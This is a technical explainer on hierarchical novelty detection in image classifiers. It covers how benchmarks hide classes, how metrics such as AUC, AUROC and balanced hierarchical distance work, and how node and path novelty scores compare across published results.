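# Detecting new sub-classes of known classes in hierarchical classifiers

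## What the task is

A classifier trained on photographs of pandas, lions and zebras has no label for an okapi, a relative of the giraffe with zebra-like stripes on its legs. A correct answer would be "an animal, but none of the known kinds". Hierarchical novelty detection is the machine-learning task of producing such answers. It uses a class hierarchy, a tree in which each class below the root is a kind of its parent. The classifier must assign each input to the most specific class in the tree that contains it.

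Take a small tree:

```
root
├── animal
│   ├── panda
│   ├── lion
│   └── zebra
└── vehicle
    ├── car
    └── truck
```

The five classes at the ends of the branches are called leaves. They are the most specific known classes, and every training photograph is labeled with one of them. Root, animal and vehicle are internal nodes, which are broader classes with known sub-classes. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to a leaf and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not.

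Suppose the classifier receives three new photographs. The first shows a lion, so the correct answer is the leaf lion. The second shows an okapi, which belongs to no leaf but is an animal. Okapi is therefore a novel sub-class of animal, and the correct answer is animal. The third shows a teapot, which belongs to no class except the root. It is an out-of-hierarchy input, and the correct answer is the root, which in practice means "unknown".

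These answers depend on the tree as well as the picture. If the tree had a node for hoofed mammals between animal and zebra, the okapi would belong there. The teapot's place can change too. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, added 300 images from an unrelated collection, Office31, to two wildlife datasets as inputs that belong at the root. They added none to their third dataset because its top-level classes are as broad as "physical object" and "matter", so a teapot would belong under "physical object" instead of at the root.

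### Softmax and the yes-or-no detector

An ordinary neural classifier computes one number for each known class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The results are all positive and sum to 1, and the class with the largest one is the prediction. With five leaves, then, panda, lion, zebra, car and truck share the whole of the probability whatever the photograph shows. Nothing is left over for "something else". Invented but plausible outputs for the three photographs might look like this:

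| Photograph | panda | lion | zebra | car | truck | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lion | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | lion |
| okapi | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.02 | animal |
| teapot | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 | root |

The exponential magnifies small differences between logits, so a lead of 2 already makes one class about seven times as probable as another. The 0.82 therefore can't safely be read as an 82% chance that this is a zebra. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They also found that the top probability is still useful for comparison, since it tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for correctly classified known ones. With a standard set of small object photographs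 as the known data and pictures of scenes as the OOD data, a randomly chosen known image had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen OOD image about 95% of the time.

That finding gave the field its baseline for OOD detection, and most detectors since then have had the same outward form. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark for medical data, defines it with a novelty score f(x) and a threshold λ. An input x counts as OOD if f(x) ≥ λ, and as ID otherwise. If the score is 1 minus the top probability, the lion gets 0.04, the okapi 0.18 and the teapot 0.45. With λ at 0.1, the detector accepts the lion and rejects the okapi and the teapot alike. With λ at 0.3, it rejects only the teapot and accepts the okapi as a zebra. The detector can't answer "animal" at any value of λ, because it has only two outputs.

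Yet the okapi's row in the table puts 0.97 of the probability on the three animals. The network has picked up that the picture shows some animal, and the yes-or-no answer throws this away. (Adding up the leaves under each parent is not a solution by itself. The same sum gives the teapot 0.75 for vehicle.)

This loss of information matters whenever someone has to act on the classifier's answer. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, point out that a binary detector built on dog breeds labels both an unfamiliar dog and an airplane as unknown. Their practical example is a self-driving car that encounters a unicycle. Much of the driving system treats bicycles, scooters and mopeds simply as slow-moving vehicles, so it can use the label "slow-moving vehicle" but gains little from "unknown object".

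Inputs like the okapi are also the hardest for binary detectors. Researchers call inputs that resemble the known classes near-OOD and those that do not far-OOD. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, distinguishes them by how hard they are to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector whose known classes are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the detector wrongly accepted 18% of images from a far-OOD set of textures and 61% from NINCO, a near-OOD set.

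Several neighbouring research areas also make a two-way decision between known and unknown inputs. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates multi-class novelty detection, which only has to tell new classes from known ones, from open-set recognition, which must also classify the known inputs correctly. Neither task involves working out where a new class belongs among the known ones.

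### The formal task

Let C be the set of all nodes in the tree and L the set of leaves. The training data are pairs (x, y) in which the label y is always in L. At test time the correct label can be any node in C, so the classifier is a function f from inputs to C. The correct label is the leaf for an input of a known class, and for any other input it is the closest known ancestor, meaning the most specific class in the hierarchy that contains the input. Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, give the example of a junco, a small songbird, whose correct label is "bird" if the hierarchy has a node for birds and none for juncos. Researchers usually measure how wrong a prediction is by counting the edges between the predicted node and the correct one. If the correct node for an okapi is the parent of "zebra",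 calling it a zebra is one edge off, while calling it a car could be three.

*Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), whose definitions most later work follows, simplifies the task by treating all the novel classes that belong directly under one node as a single class. The classifier has no prior information about any novel class, so it has no basis for telling apart two with the same closest known ancestor. If the closest known ancestor of both okapi and walrus is animal, the correct answer for both is "animal". The paper also merges any internal node that has only one child with that child, since the two would have exactly the same training data. Its test doesn't cover new varieties beneath a leaf, so a rare subspecies of lion counts as a lion.

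In the example tree, f has eight possible answers, and labelled photographs exist for five of them. The other three are "animal other than panda, lion or zebra", which is the class the okapi needs, "vehicle other than car or truck", and "neither animal nor vehicle". These three have no training examples by construction. For instance, a photograph of a lion shows an animal, but it can't be an example of the okapi's class, and every animal in the training data is a panda, a lion or a zebra. Wallin and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the task as multi-class classification over internal categories for which no labelled data exist, and consider it much harder than binary detection.

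The number of these empty classes grows with the hierarchy. Lee and colleagues built a hierarchy from ImageNet with 1,000 leaves and 396 broader classes above them, then tested on images from about 16,000 novel classes. Their two methods have shaped most later ones. The top-down method starts at the root and moves towards a leaf, stopping where the next step is too uncertain. The flattened method adds one stand-in novel class under each internal node and finds substitute training data for it.

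### Two demands that pull against each other

A good classifier for this task assigns known inputs to their leaves and novel inputs to nodes above the leaves. It is easy to do only one of these. Wallin and colleagues note that always predicting a leaf is trivially the best policy for known inputs, but it is wrong for every novel input. A classifier that always predicts the root is never too specific, but it is useless because it never assigns a known input to its leaf.

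A classifier's output can show the same uncertainty for a known input as for a novel one. Suppose the network gives a lion photographed at dusk, half hidden by grass, a probability of 0.82 for lion, the same top probability the okapi received for zebra. A threshold on this number that stops the okapi at animal will also stop the lion there, which is under-prediction, an answer less specific than the correct one. If the threshold lets the lion through to its leaf, the okapi will be classified as a zebra, which is over-prediction. Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other, so separating the two inputs requires a better score.

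Chen and colleagues argue that the conflict starts in training. A network has to learn features that distinguish many similar classes, but it also needs a tight boundary around each class to exclude unfamiliar classes related to it. They describe these as opposing objectives and suggest that information about how the classes relate to each other could help to place the boundaries. That suggestion is a hypothesis, and how much hierarchies help has to be tested empirically.

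Using a strong binary detector does not remove the conflict and can add another error. In *Hierarchical Novelty Detection via Fine-Grained Evidence Allocation* (2024), Spandan Pyakurel and Qi Yu observe that ordinary novelty detectors are designed to place new inputs as far as possible from all known classes. Their example is a hierarchy of traffic signs with "stop" and "yield" under regulatory signs. A "do not enter" sign is new but is also regulatory, and a detector that gives it a very high novelty score may push it out of the hierarchy. The sign needs to be far from "stop" and "yield" but still close to their parent class.

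### History and names

The idea predates the deep networks now used for it. In *Beyond Novelty Detection*, Weinshall, Hermansky and colleagues (2008) studied "incongruent events", in which a general classifier accepts an input but the more specific ones reject it, as with a dog of an unknown breed. For the okapi, the test compares the output of a direct model of "animal" with the sum of the outputs of the panda, lion and zebra models. An "animal" output far above that sum signals a new sub-class. They tested the idea on recordings of people's faces and voices, trying to tell a new individual from the known ones. Rejection by separate one-class models gave mediocre results, so they switched to classifiers trained to discriminate between the known individuals. They wrote that an input rejected by every classifier, as a teapot would be here, usually needs no special attention.

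Ten years later, Lee and colleagues defined this task and named it hierarchical novelty detection. In their motivating example, an ordinary detector cannot determine whether a cat-like picture shows a new kind of cat or a new kind of animal. They wanted "new cat", "new dog" and "new animal" to be separate answers, given at whatever depth of the tree the evidence supports.

Researchers have not settled on a name for the task. In 2025 the *ProHOC* group called it hierarchical out-of-distribution detection, while Pyakurel and Yu (2025), in *Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy*, called it fine-grained open-set detection. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), on recognising human activities from sensor data, presents a "hierarchical open-set classifier", which can assign an activity missing from the training data, such as riding in an elevator, to an internal node. By 2026 Wallin and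 colleagues preferred hierarchical open-set classification, because the aim is to classify unknown inputs and not just to reject them. The setting is essentially the same, though the groups have not always known of each other's work. *ProHOC* mentions only the work of Chen and colleagues as a comparable predecessor; a year later the same group traced the problem back to 2018. A literature search should therefore include all four names.

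### Zero-shot learning and category discovery

Two other lines of research also deal with classes that have no labelled examples, and they are easy to confuse with this one.

In zero-shot learning, the classifier receives side information about the new classes, such as a list of attributes or a text description. If okapi is described as "brown coat, striped legs, long neck", the classifier might label the photograph "okapi", which is more specific than "animal". But someone must have expected okapis and described them. Lee and colleagues stress that even generalized zero-shot learning, where test inputs may come from known or new classes, cannot recognise a class without such a description. Hierarchical novelty detection needs only the tree of known classes. Lee and colleagues add that a reliable broad label can serve people better than an error-prone narrow one, which seems right for the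 unicycle but less obviously so for a biologist who wants the species.

Category discovery, which Yang and colleagues call novelty discovery, looks for new classes in a collection of unlabelled data that is available in advance. A few hundred okapi photographs in such a collection could form a cluster, and so a new class next to zebra, but a single okapi photograph given to a working classifier could not. Category discovery is closest to hierarchical novelty detection when it takes place inside an existing taxonomy. In one setting in *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery* (2026), each group of sibling classes contains some known classes and at least one withheld class, and the model has to discover the withheld ones. These are novel sub-classes in the same sense as okapi, but the model is meant to output a new class beside the known siblings, whereas hierarchical novelty detection would return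 their parent.

A method can train on unlabelled data and still only detect new classes, without sorting the novel inputs into classes. Wallin and colleagues train on an unlabelled mixture of known and novel classes, but their classifier assigns each input to an existing node in the tree. They point out that methods that do sort novel inputs into new classes typically assume that the number of new classes is known or that the classes are of similar size.

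## How test sets are built and predictions scored

To test a classifier on novel classes, researchers need photographs that it has not trained on and whose correct place in the tree they know. They usually get them by taking a dataset that already has a hierarchy and hiding some of its classes. Suppose the full dataset looks like this:

```
root
├── animal
│   ├── panda
│   ├── lion
│   ├── zebra
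│   └── okapi          (hidden)
├── vehicle
│   ├── car
│   └── truck
└── kitchenware        (hidden)
    ├── teapot
    └── frying pan
```

The test designer removes a node and everything beneath it, trains the classifier on the rest, and relabels each removed photograph with its closest remaining ancestor. Removing okapi makes "animal" the correct answer for the okapi photographs. Removing kitchenware also removes teapot and frying pan, and the correct answer for both becomes the root. Wallin and colleagues built the three benchmarks for *ProHOC* this way. For example, they removed the 737-500 and the 737-700 from a collection of aircraft photographs, which made the family "Boeing 737" the correct answer for both.

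Hiding a class sometimes leaves its parent with only one child, as would happen to vehicle if the designer hid car. Wallin and colleagues delete such a parent and attach the remaining child to its grandparent. This can also change the correct answers. If vehicle is deleted, for example, the correct answer for a car becomes the root, its closest remaining ancestor.

### Hard and easy tests

Removing a deep node usually makes a hard test, because close relatives of the hidden class stay in the training data. If okapis are hidden, for example, the classifier has to tell them apart from zebras. Removing a shallow node also removes the close relatives, so if teapots are hidden, nothing in the training data looks much like them.

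Chen and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet. They used the top softmax probability as the score and checked how often a random image from a known class scored higher than a random image from a hidden class. Guessing would give 50%. On a 100-class version, this happened 93% of the time for classes hidden near the root and 72% for hidden leaves, though the 72% comes from only two leaf classes. The gap was smaller on the full 1,000-class version, which had 54 to 101 hidden classes at each level of difficulty. There, the results were 80% for shallow classes, 79% for intermediate ones and 74% for deep ones.

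Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, graded difficulty more finely. They trained on 745 bird species and sorted the hidden species by "hops". A species one hop away shares its parent with a known species, and a species two hops away shares its grandparent. The scale goes up to seven hops, which includes plants and fungi. At one hop, the same kind of comparison was right only 68% of the time. Detection generally became easier with distance, but distance in the tree is only a rough guide to how different two things look. Plants and fungi at seven hops were harder to detect than the animals at six, possibly because plants often appear in the background of the bird photographs used for training.

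A designer can also accidentally make a test easier by hiding all of the okapi's close relatives along with it, because the okapi's nearest known class is then further away than its depth suggests. As a safeguard, the supplement to *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* describes keeping one sibling in the training set for each class that might be hidden. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Sagar Vaze and colleagues did not use a tree for their bird tests. They sorted hidden species into easy, medium and hard by how many labelled visual features, such as bill shape and foot colour, each shared with a known species.

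### The main datasets

The table gives the sizes of the main benchmarks after the designers separated known from novel classes. The last number counts the novel classes. There are fewer distinct correct answers because many novel classes share the same closest known ancestor.

| Dataset | Content | Known leaves | Internal nodes | Novel classes | Split by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | objects and animals | 1,000 | 396 | about 16,000 | Lee and colleagues |
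| CUB | bird species | 150 | 43 | 50 | Lee and colleagues |
| AwA2 | mammals | 40 | 21 | 10 | Lee and colleagues |
| FGVC-Aircraft | aircraft variants | 80 | 28 | 20 | Wallin and colleagues |
| iNaturalist19 | plants, animals and fungi | 721 | 77 | 289 | Wallin and colleagues |
| SimpleHierImageNet | objects and animals | 518 | 63 | 80 | Wallin and colleagues |

ImageNet is the exception to the hiding procedure. Lee and colleagues kept all 1,000 classes of the usual training set as known and took their novel classes from the much larger full collection. They left out any class that lay beneath a known leaf or had fewer than 50 images, then drew 50 images from each remaining class, which gave 800,000 novel test images and 50,000 known ones. The hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of other things. A class in WordNet can have several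 parents, so some novel classes have more than one correct answer.

CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) and AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) are much smaller. CUB has about 12,000 images and AwA2 has about 37,000. FGVC-Aircraft has three levels: manufacturer, family and variant. SimpleHierImageNet is a part of ImageNet whose hierarchy Wallin and colleagues rearranged to follow visual similarity.

iNaturalist19 shows how much the preparation can change a tree. *Grafit* (2020), a paper on learning from coarse labels, lists 1,010 species in the full dataset and 179 groups above them, from kingdoms down to genera. The benchmark version has 77 internal nodes.

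*Hierarchical Novelty Detection via Fine-Grained Evidence Allocation* uses two more datasets. One is a reduced ImageNet with 150 known and 50 novel classes, and the other has 164 known and 39 novel types of traffic sign.

### Known accuracy, novel accuracy and the curve between them

Known accuracy is the share of known test images that the classifier assigns to the correct leaf. Novel accuracy is the share of novel test images that it assigns to their closest known ancestor. Raising either one can lower the other, so a single pair of values is weak evidence of how good a classifier is.

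Lee and colleagues vary how often a flattened classifier chooses internal nodes by adding the same bias to the logits of all its novel classes. A larger bias makes it choose internal nodes more often. The example here uses invented results for four photographs of lions, three of okapis and one of a teapot. The "lead" is the best leaf's logit minus the best novel class's logit, so the prediction switches from the leaf to the internal node once the bias exceeds the lead.

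| Photograph | Best leaf | Best internal node | Lead | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lion 1 | lion | animal | 6 | lion |
| lion 2 | lion | animal | 4 | lion |
| lion 3 | lion | animal | 2 | lion |
| lion 4 | zebra | animal | 3 | lion |
| okapi 1 | zebra | animal | −1 | animal |
| okapi 2 | zebra | animal | 1 | animal |
| okapi 3 | panda | animal | 5 | animal |
| teapot | car | vehicle | 2.5 | root |

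With no bias, three of the four lions are right and so is okapi 1, which gives 75% known accuracy and 25% novel accuracy. Other biases give other pairs:

| Bias | Known accuracy | Novel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 0% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 5.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 7 | 0% | 75% |

Plotting novel accuracy against known accuracy for these pairs gives a descending staircase. The area under it, usually written AUC, summarises the trade-off without depending on any one bias. Here it is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.4375, or about 44%. Papers also report novel accuracy at the point where known accuracy is 50%, sometimes written NA@50, which is 50% in this example.

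This curve may not reach 100% on either axis. Lion 4 and the teapot are wrong at every bias, because the lion's best leaf is zebra and the teapot's best internal node is vehicle. Even if every novel photograph had a smaller lead than every lion, the area would be only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. Small areas are therefore normal on large hierarchies. The best area in Lee and colleagues' ImageNet experiment was 14%, which does not mean the method did worse than guessing.

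NA@50 is measured where the classifier gets half of its known inputs wrong, and few users would accept that if the same network could reach 75%. For users who need high known accuracy, the relevant part of the curve is where known accuracy is high, and novel accuracy is often much lower there. The curve also doesn't show how to choose the bias, which Wallin and colleagues point out is difficult without labelled novel data.

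### AUROC

The percentages in the comparison of hard and easy tests are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the standard measure for yes-or-no detectors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

In the example, a small lead can serve as a sign of novelty. Pairing each of the four lion photographs with each of the four novel ones gives 16 pairs. The novel photograph has the smaller lead in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 75%.

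AUROC does not depend on which internal node the classifier chooses. If the best internal node for all three okapis had been vehicle instead of animal, with the same leads, the AUROC would still be 75%, but novel accuracy would be zero at every bias. A high AUROC shows that a score can separate known from novel inputs, which a hierarchical classifier needs, but it is no evidence that the classifier can assign novel inputs to the correct internal node.

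AUROC can also be too strict. Chen and colleagues point out that it counts an error when the classifier is less certain about an image from a known class than about one from a novel class. But a hierarchical classifier could answer "animal" for a blurred lion, and that may be what a user wants. They consider hierarchical distance the better measure when known and novel classes are closely related.

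### Hierarchical distance

Hierarchical distance is the number of edges between the predicted and the correct node, so it gives partial credit for near misses. Classifying an okapi as a panda is an error of one edge, while classifying it as a car is an error of three.

Both Chen's and Wallin's groups split this distance into two parts. They find the lowest common ancestor, the deepest node that contains both the predicted and the correct node (either of which may itself be that ancestor). The over-prediction part is the number of edges from there down to the prediction, and the under-prediction part is the number down to the correct node:

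distance = d(common ancestor, prediction) + d(common ancestor, correct node).

| Input | Prediction | Over-prediction | Under-prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| okapi | panda | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| okapi | root | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| okapi | car | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| lion | animal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| lion | panda | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| teapot | car | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When both parts of the distance are above zero, the classifier has taken a wrong branch. Chen and colleagues found that their classifier's errors on novel images were mostly over-predictions, while its predictions for known images tended to stop one node too early. The total distance alone does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

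The first two rows of the table have the same total distance but very different consequences. The prediction "panda" is false and someone may act on it, whereas "root" is true but uninformative. Which is worse depends on the use. A wildlife survey might prefer to send an unknown animal to an expert, while a driving system might need at least a rough category. Because the total doesn't distinguish these errors, the two parts of the distance should be reported separately.

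A mean distance can also stay nearly the same while the classifier's behaviour changes a lot. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a stopping threshold lowered known accuracy from 82.75% to 74.46%, but the mean distance for known images only went from 0.4045 to 0.4005 because increases and decreases in distance almost cancelled out. On the example tree, a lion that stops at animal instead of reaching its leaf adds one edge, while a lion that stops there instead of being called a panda saves one.

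Finally, a distance counted in edges depends on how finely the hierarchy is divided. Adding a "hoofed mammal" node above zebra would lengthen some paths without changing any photograph. According to *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025), ImageNet's classes lie 5 to 19 levels deep, while FGVC-Aircraft has three levels. A mean distance of 1.2 on ImageNet is therefore not equivalent to the same score on FGVC-Aircraft.

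### Balanced averages and the 50:50 mix

Hidden classes are spread unevenly over the tree, so a plain average mostly reflects the nodes with the most test images. Wallin and colleagues instead compute a balanced mean hierarchical distance (BMHD). They average the distances for each correct node first, and then average over the nodes:

BMHD(C′) = (1/|C′|) · Σ over c in C′ of [(1/n_c) · Σ over i of dist(f(xᵢ), c)].

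Here C′ is the set of correct nodes under consideration, n_c is the number of test images that belong at node c, and f(xᵢ) is the prediction for the i-th of those images.

With no bias, the three okapis in the example have distances 0, 1 and 1, and the teapot, which the classifier labels a car, has distance 2. The plain mean is 1. The balanced mean is 1.33, the average of 2/3 for animal (the okapis) and 2 for the root (the teapot). It is higher because the single teapot counts as much as all three okapis. The mean distance for the lions is 0.5, since lion 4 is two edges off and the others are correct.

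Wallin and colleagues then average the known and novel results with equal weight:

MixBMHD = 0.5 × (BMHD_ID + BMHD_OOD).

In the example this gives 0.5 × (0.5 + 1.33) = 0.92. Balanced accuracy on known and novel classes is averaged in the same way. A classifier that cannot handle novel classes can still get a reasonable average. On SimpleHierImageNet, an ordinary classifier that always predicts a leaf scored 39.8%, the average of 79.7% on known classes and 0% on novel ones.

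The equal weights amount to an assumption that half of all inputs are novel. But SimpleHierImageNet has about four novel test images for each known one, and FGVC-Aircraft has two known images for each novel one. There is also no reason to expect an even mix in use. For example, a camera in a well-studied forest may rarely photograph a new species.

Which classifier scores better can depend on how known and novel inputs are weighted. With a bias of 5.5, the predictions for three of the lions stop at animal, and the BMHD for known inputs rises from 0.5 to 0.75. All the okapis are now classified correctly and the teapot's prediction is one edge off, so the BMHD for novel inputs falls from 1.33 to 0.5. With equal weights, the bias improves the average from 0.92 to 0.63. If only 1% of inputs are novel, the unbiased classifier is better, at 0.51 against 0.75. The two are level when about 23% of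 inputs are novel. If a paper reports known and novel results separately, readers can apply their own proportions.

### Why the published tables do not form one ranking

In 2025 Wallin and colleagues wrote that the task had no established datasets or evaluation methods, and they made their own. Lee and colleagues had reported AUC and NA@50, while Chen and colleagues had reported AUROC and hierarchical distance, and there is no formula for converting one of these metrics into another.

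Papers that use the same dataset may still hide different classes or use different trees. Lee and colleagues' tree for CUB has 43 internal nodes, while the version in *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* has 51 groups above the species. In a related zero-shot experiment on AwA2, Lee and colleagues hid a different set of classes to make the tree more balanced, and one unchanged method's area under the curve rose from 51% to 60%.

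The backbone, the network that turns an image into features, can matter more than the method built on top of it. On SimpleHierImageNet, Wallin and colleagues' method had a MixBMHD of 1.21, and the next-best method had 1.28 with the same type of backbone. Using DINOv2, a larger pretrained network, with their own method lowered this to 0.86. But DINOv2 had already been trained on images of the hidden classes, though without their labels, so those classes were not entirely new to it. Chen and colleagues trained their networks from scratch to avoid this kind of leak. Lang and colleagues did the same, and noted that pretraining on ImageNet would have required removing 269 wild animal classes that might overlap with their data.

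Rerunning the same method can give different scores. *Hierarchical Novelty Detection via Fine-Grained Evidence Allocation* includes a rerun of one of Lee and colleagues' flattened methods, with the same numbers of known and novel classes. The rerun's NA@50 was 42.25% on CUB, compared with 40.78% in the original paper, and 47.82% on AwA2, compared with 50.00%. A lead of one or two points over a figure copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

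## Novelty scores at a node and along a path

To answer "animal" for the okapi, a classifier needs a number that comes out differently for a new animal than for a known one. The top softmax probability is one such number. A class hierarchy makes others possible, because a network can output a separate probability distribution over the children of each internal node. Such a network is a hierarchical softmax classifier. On the example tree it has three small softmax functions, and its outputs for the three photographs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

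| Photograph | At root: animal, vehicle | At animal: panda, lion, zebra | At vehicle: car, truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| lion | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| okapi | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| teapot | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.65, 0.35 |

The distributions at lower nodes are conditional on the parent class. The teapot's 0.65 for car means that if the object is a vehicle, it is a car with probability 0.65.

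### Scores at one node

Let a node have K children with probabilities p₁ to p_K. The maximum softmax probability is just the largest of them:

MSP(p) = max(p₁, …, p_K).

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the highest softmax probability among all the leaves. The same score can be computed among the children of a single node, where a low value suggests novelty. At the animal node, it is 0.96 for the lion and 0.65 for the okapi. The score does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other children.

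Entropy uses the whole distribution:

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K).

Entropy is zero when one child has all the probability and highest when all children have equal probability. With natural logarithms, the entropy at the animal node is 0.20 for the lion and 0.89 for the okapi.

A third score measures how far the distribution is from the uniform distribution u, which gives each child 1/K. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

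D(p‖u) = log K − H(p).

At any one node this ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, only in reverse: the lion gets 0.90 and the okapi 0.21. Swapping the two distributions gives a different score,

D(u‖p) = −log K − (log p₁ + … + log p_K)/K,

which has no upper limit and depends heavily on the least likely child. For the lion it is 1.52. If the lion's output changed from (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) to (0.0399, 0.96, 0.0001), D(u‖p) would double to 3.06, while D(p‖u) would only go from 0.90 to 0.93.

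### Scores along a path

The path probability of a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the steps from the root to that leaf. For the lion this is 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.94. The path probabilities of all the leaves sum to 1, and the predicted leaf is the one with the highest. Chen and colleagues use that highest value as the hierarchical counterpart of the top softmax probability. They also propose two entropy scores, the mean and the minimum entropy of the nodes on the predicted path, from the root to the predicted leaf's parent.

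The predicted leaves here are lion, zebra and car, and the scores are:

| Score | lion | okapi | teapot | Sign of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path probability | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.39 | low |
| Entropy at the root | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.67 | high |
| Entropy at the predicted leaf's parent | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.65 | high |
| Mean path entropy | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.66 | high |
| Minimum path entropy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | high |

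The two single-node rows show where the classifier is uncertain. The okapi's entropy is low at the root and high at animal, so the answer should be "animal". Minimum path entropy hides this pattern because a single confident step anywhere on the path makes it small. The okapi therefore scores nearly as low as the lion, and only the teapot scores clearly higher.

### The "others" class in MOS

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, divide the leaves into groups and add a class called "others" to each group. On the example tree, one group would contain panda, lion, zebra and others, and the second car, truck and others. Each group has its own softmax. In training, a photograph of a lion counts as "lion" in the animal group and as "others" in the vehicle group, so the network gets examples of "others" without any outside images. At test time, an input that belongs to no group should get a high "others"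 probability everywhere. The minimum others score is therefore

S(x) = −min over all groups k of p(others in group k).

Because of the minus sign, higher scores mean more familiar inputs. Suppose the lion's "others" probabilities are 0.03 in the animal group and 0.97 in the vehicle group, the okapi's are 0.20 and 0.96, and the teapot's are 0.90 and 0.70. Their scores are then −0.03, −0.20 and −0.70.

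Huang and Li wanted a score that would still work with many classes. When they raised the number of known ImageNet classes from 50 to 1,000, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted using the top softmax probability rose from 17% to 77%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. Their score, MOS, cut this to 40% with the 1,000 classes divided into eight groups, such as animal, artifact and plant. Accuracy on known classes hardly changed, at 75.16% compared with 75.20%.

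However, their OOD images showed scenes, textures and plants outside ImageNet, so these results are little evidence of how well new kinds of lion-like or zebra-like animals would be detected. Detection may also be worse for such animals because the animal group learns "others" from cars and trucks, and never from an animal that is not a panda, lion or zebra, so nothing in training raises the okapi's score of 0.20.

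### Two problems of scale

The highest possible entropy at a node with K children is log K, so entropies aren't directly comparable between nodes with different numbers of children. The maximum is 0.69 for two children, 1.10 for three and 4.61 for a hundred. In the example, the okapi has a higher entropy at animal (0.89) than the teapot has at vehicle (0.65), but the teapot's split is closer to even. Its entropy is 93% of the maximum for two children, while the okapi's is 81% of the maximum for three.

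Dividing entropy by log K puts every node on a scale from 0 to 1, but the values still aren't comparable between nodes. At a node whose only children are car and truck, an even split between them scores 1. At a node with 100 children, an even split between just two of them scores 0.15, although two classes are equally likely in both cases. Divergence from uniform also depends on the number of children. It is always zero for an even split across all children, but a completely confident output scores 0.69 at a node with two children and 4.61 at a node with 100. A method that compares either score with a single cut-off for the whole tree is therefore stricter at some nodes than at others.

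Path probability shrinks with depth, even when every step is confident. Three steps at 0.9 give 0.73. Chen and colleagues' ImageNet hierarchy is up to 15 levels deep, and 15 steps at 0.9 give 0.21, which is lower than the teapot's 0.39. This drop is reasonable for a probability, since a longer path has more chances to go wrong, but it makes path probability misleading as a novelty score because a known class deep in the tree can look more novel than the teapot.

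Averaging over the path removes the effect of depth but can hide the one step that indicates novelty. If an input from a new sub-class has fourteen steps at 0.99 and a last one at 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.93, so it looks more familiar than an input from a known sub-class with fifteen steps at 0.9. Mean entropy dilutes a single uncertain node in the same way.

### Results for close and distant novelty

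Chen and colleagues tested the top softmax probability, MOS and the path scores on classes hidden at different depths. The table gives AUROC in percent. For the three path scores, they also trained the network to split probability evenly at nodes off the correct path. ODIN is a variant of the softmax baseline that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image.

| Score | 100-class version, deep | 100-class version, shallow | 1,000-class version, deep | 1,000-class version, intermediate | 1,000-class version, shallow |
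|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 72 | 93 | 74 | 79 | 80 |
| ODIN | 73 | 96 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| MOS | 70 | 97 | 75 | 74 | 87 |
| Path probability | 79 | 95 | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| Mean path entropy | 79 | 97 | 64 | 77 | 84 |
| Minimum path entropy | 77 | 98 | 61 | 59 | 70 |

Every score did better on shallow classes than on deep ones. On the 100-class version, AUROC across all the variants tested was 69% to 79% for deep classes and 91% to 98% for shallow ones. The deep figures depend on only two hidden classes, so small differences among them mean little. The gap between shallow and deep classes was large for MOS, as its training procedure would suggest.

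No score was best throughout. Minimum path entropy had the highest AUROC on the 100-class version overall, at 94%, and the lowest on the 1,000-class version, at 62%. Chen and colleagues suspect the drop comes from the weights in their training loss, which become extremely small for some branches of a deep, unbalanced tree. The definition of the score probably contributes too, because one confident step on the path is enough to make a novel input look known. The shallow hidden classes were at level 2 on the 100-class version, close to the root, but at levels 3 to 6 on the 1,000-class version, so there were more steps at which the classifier could be confident before the novel class left the known tree.

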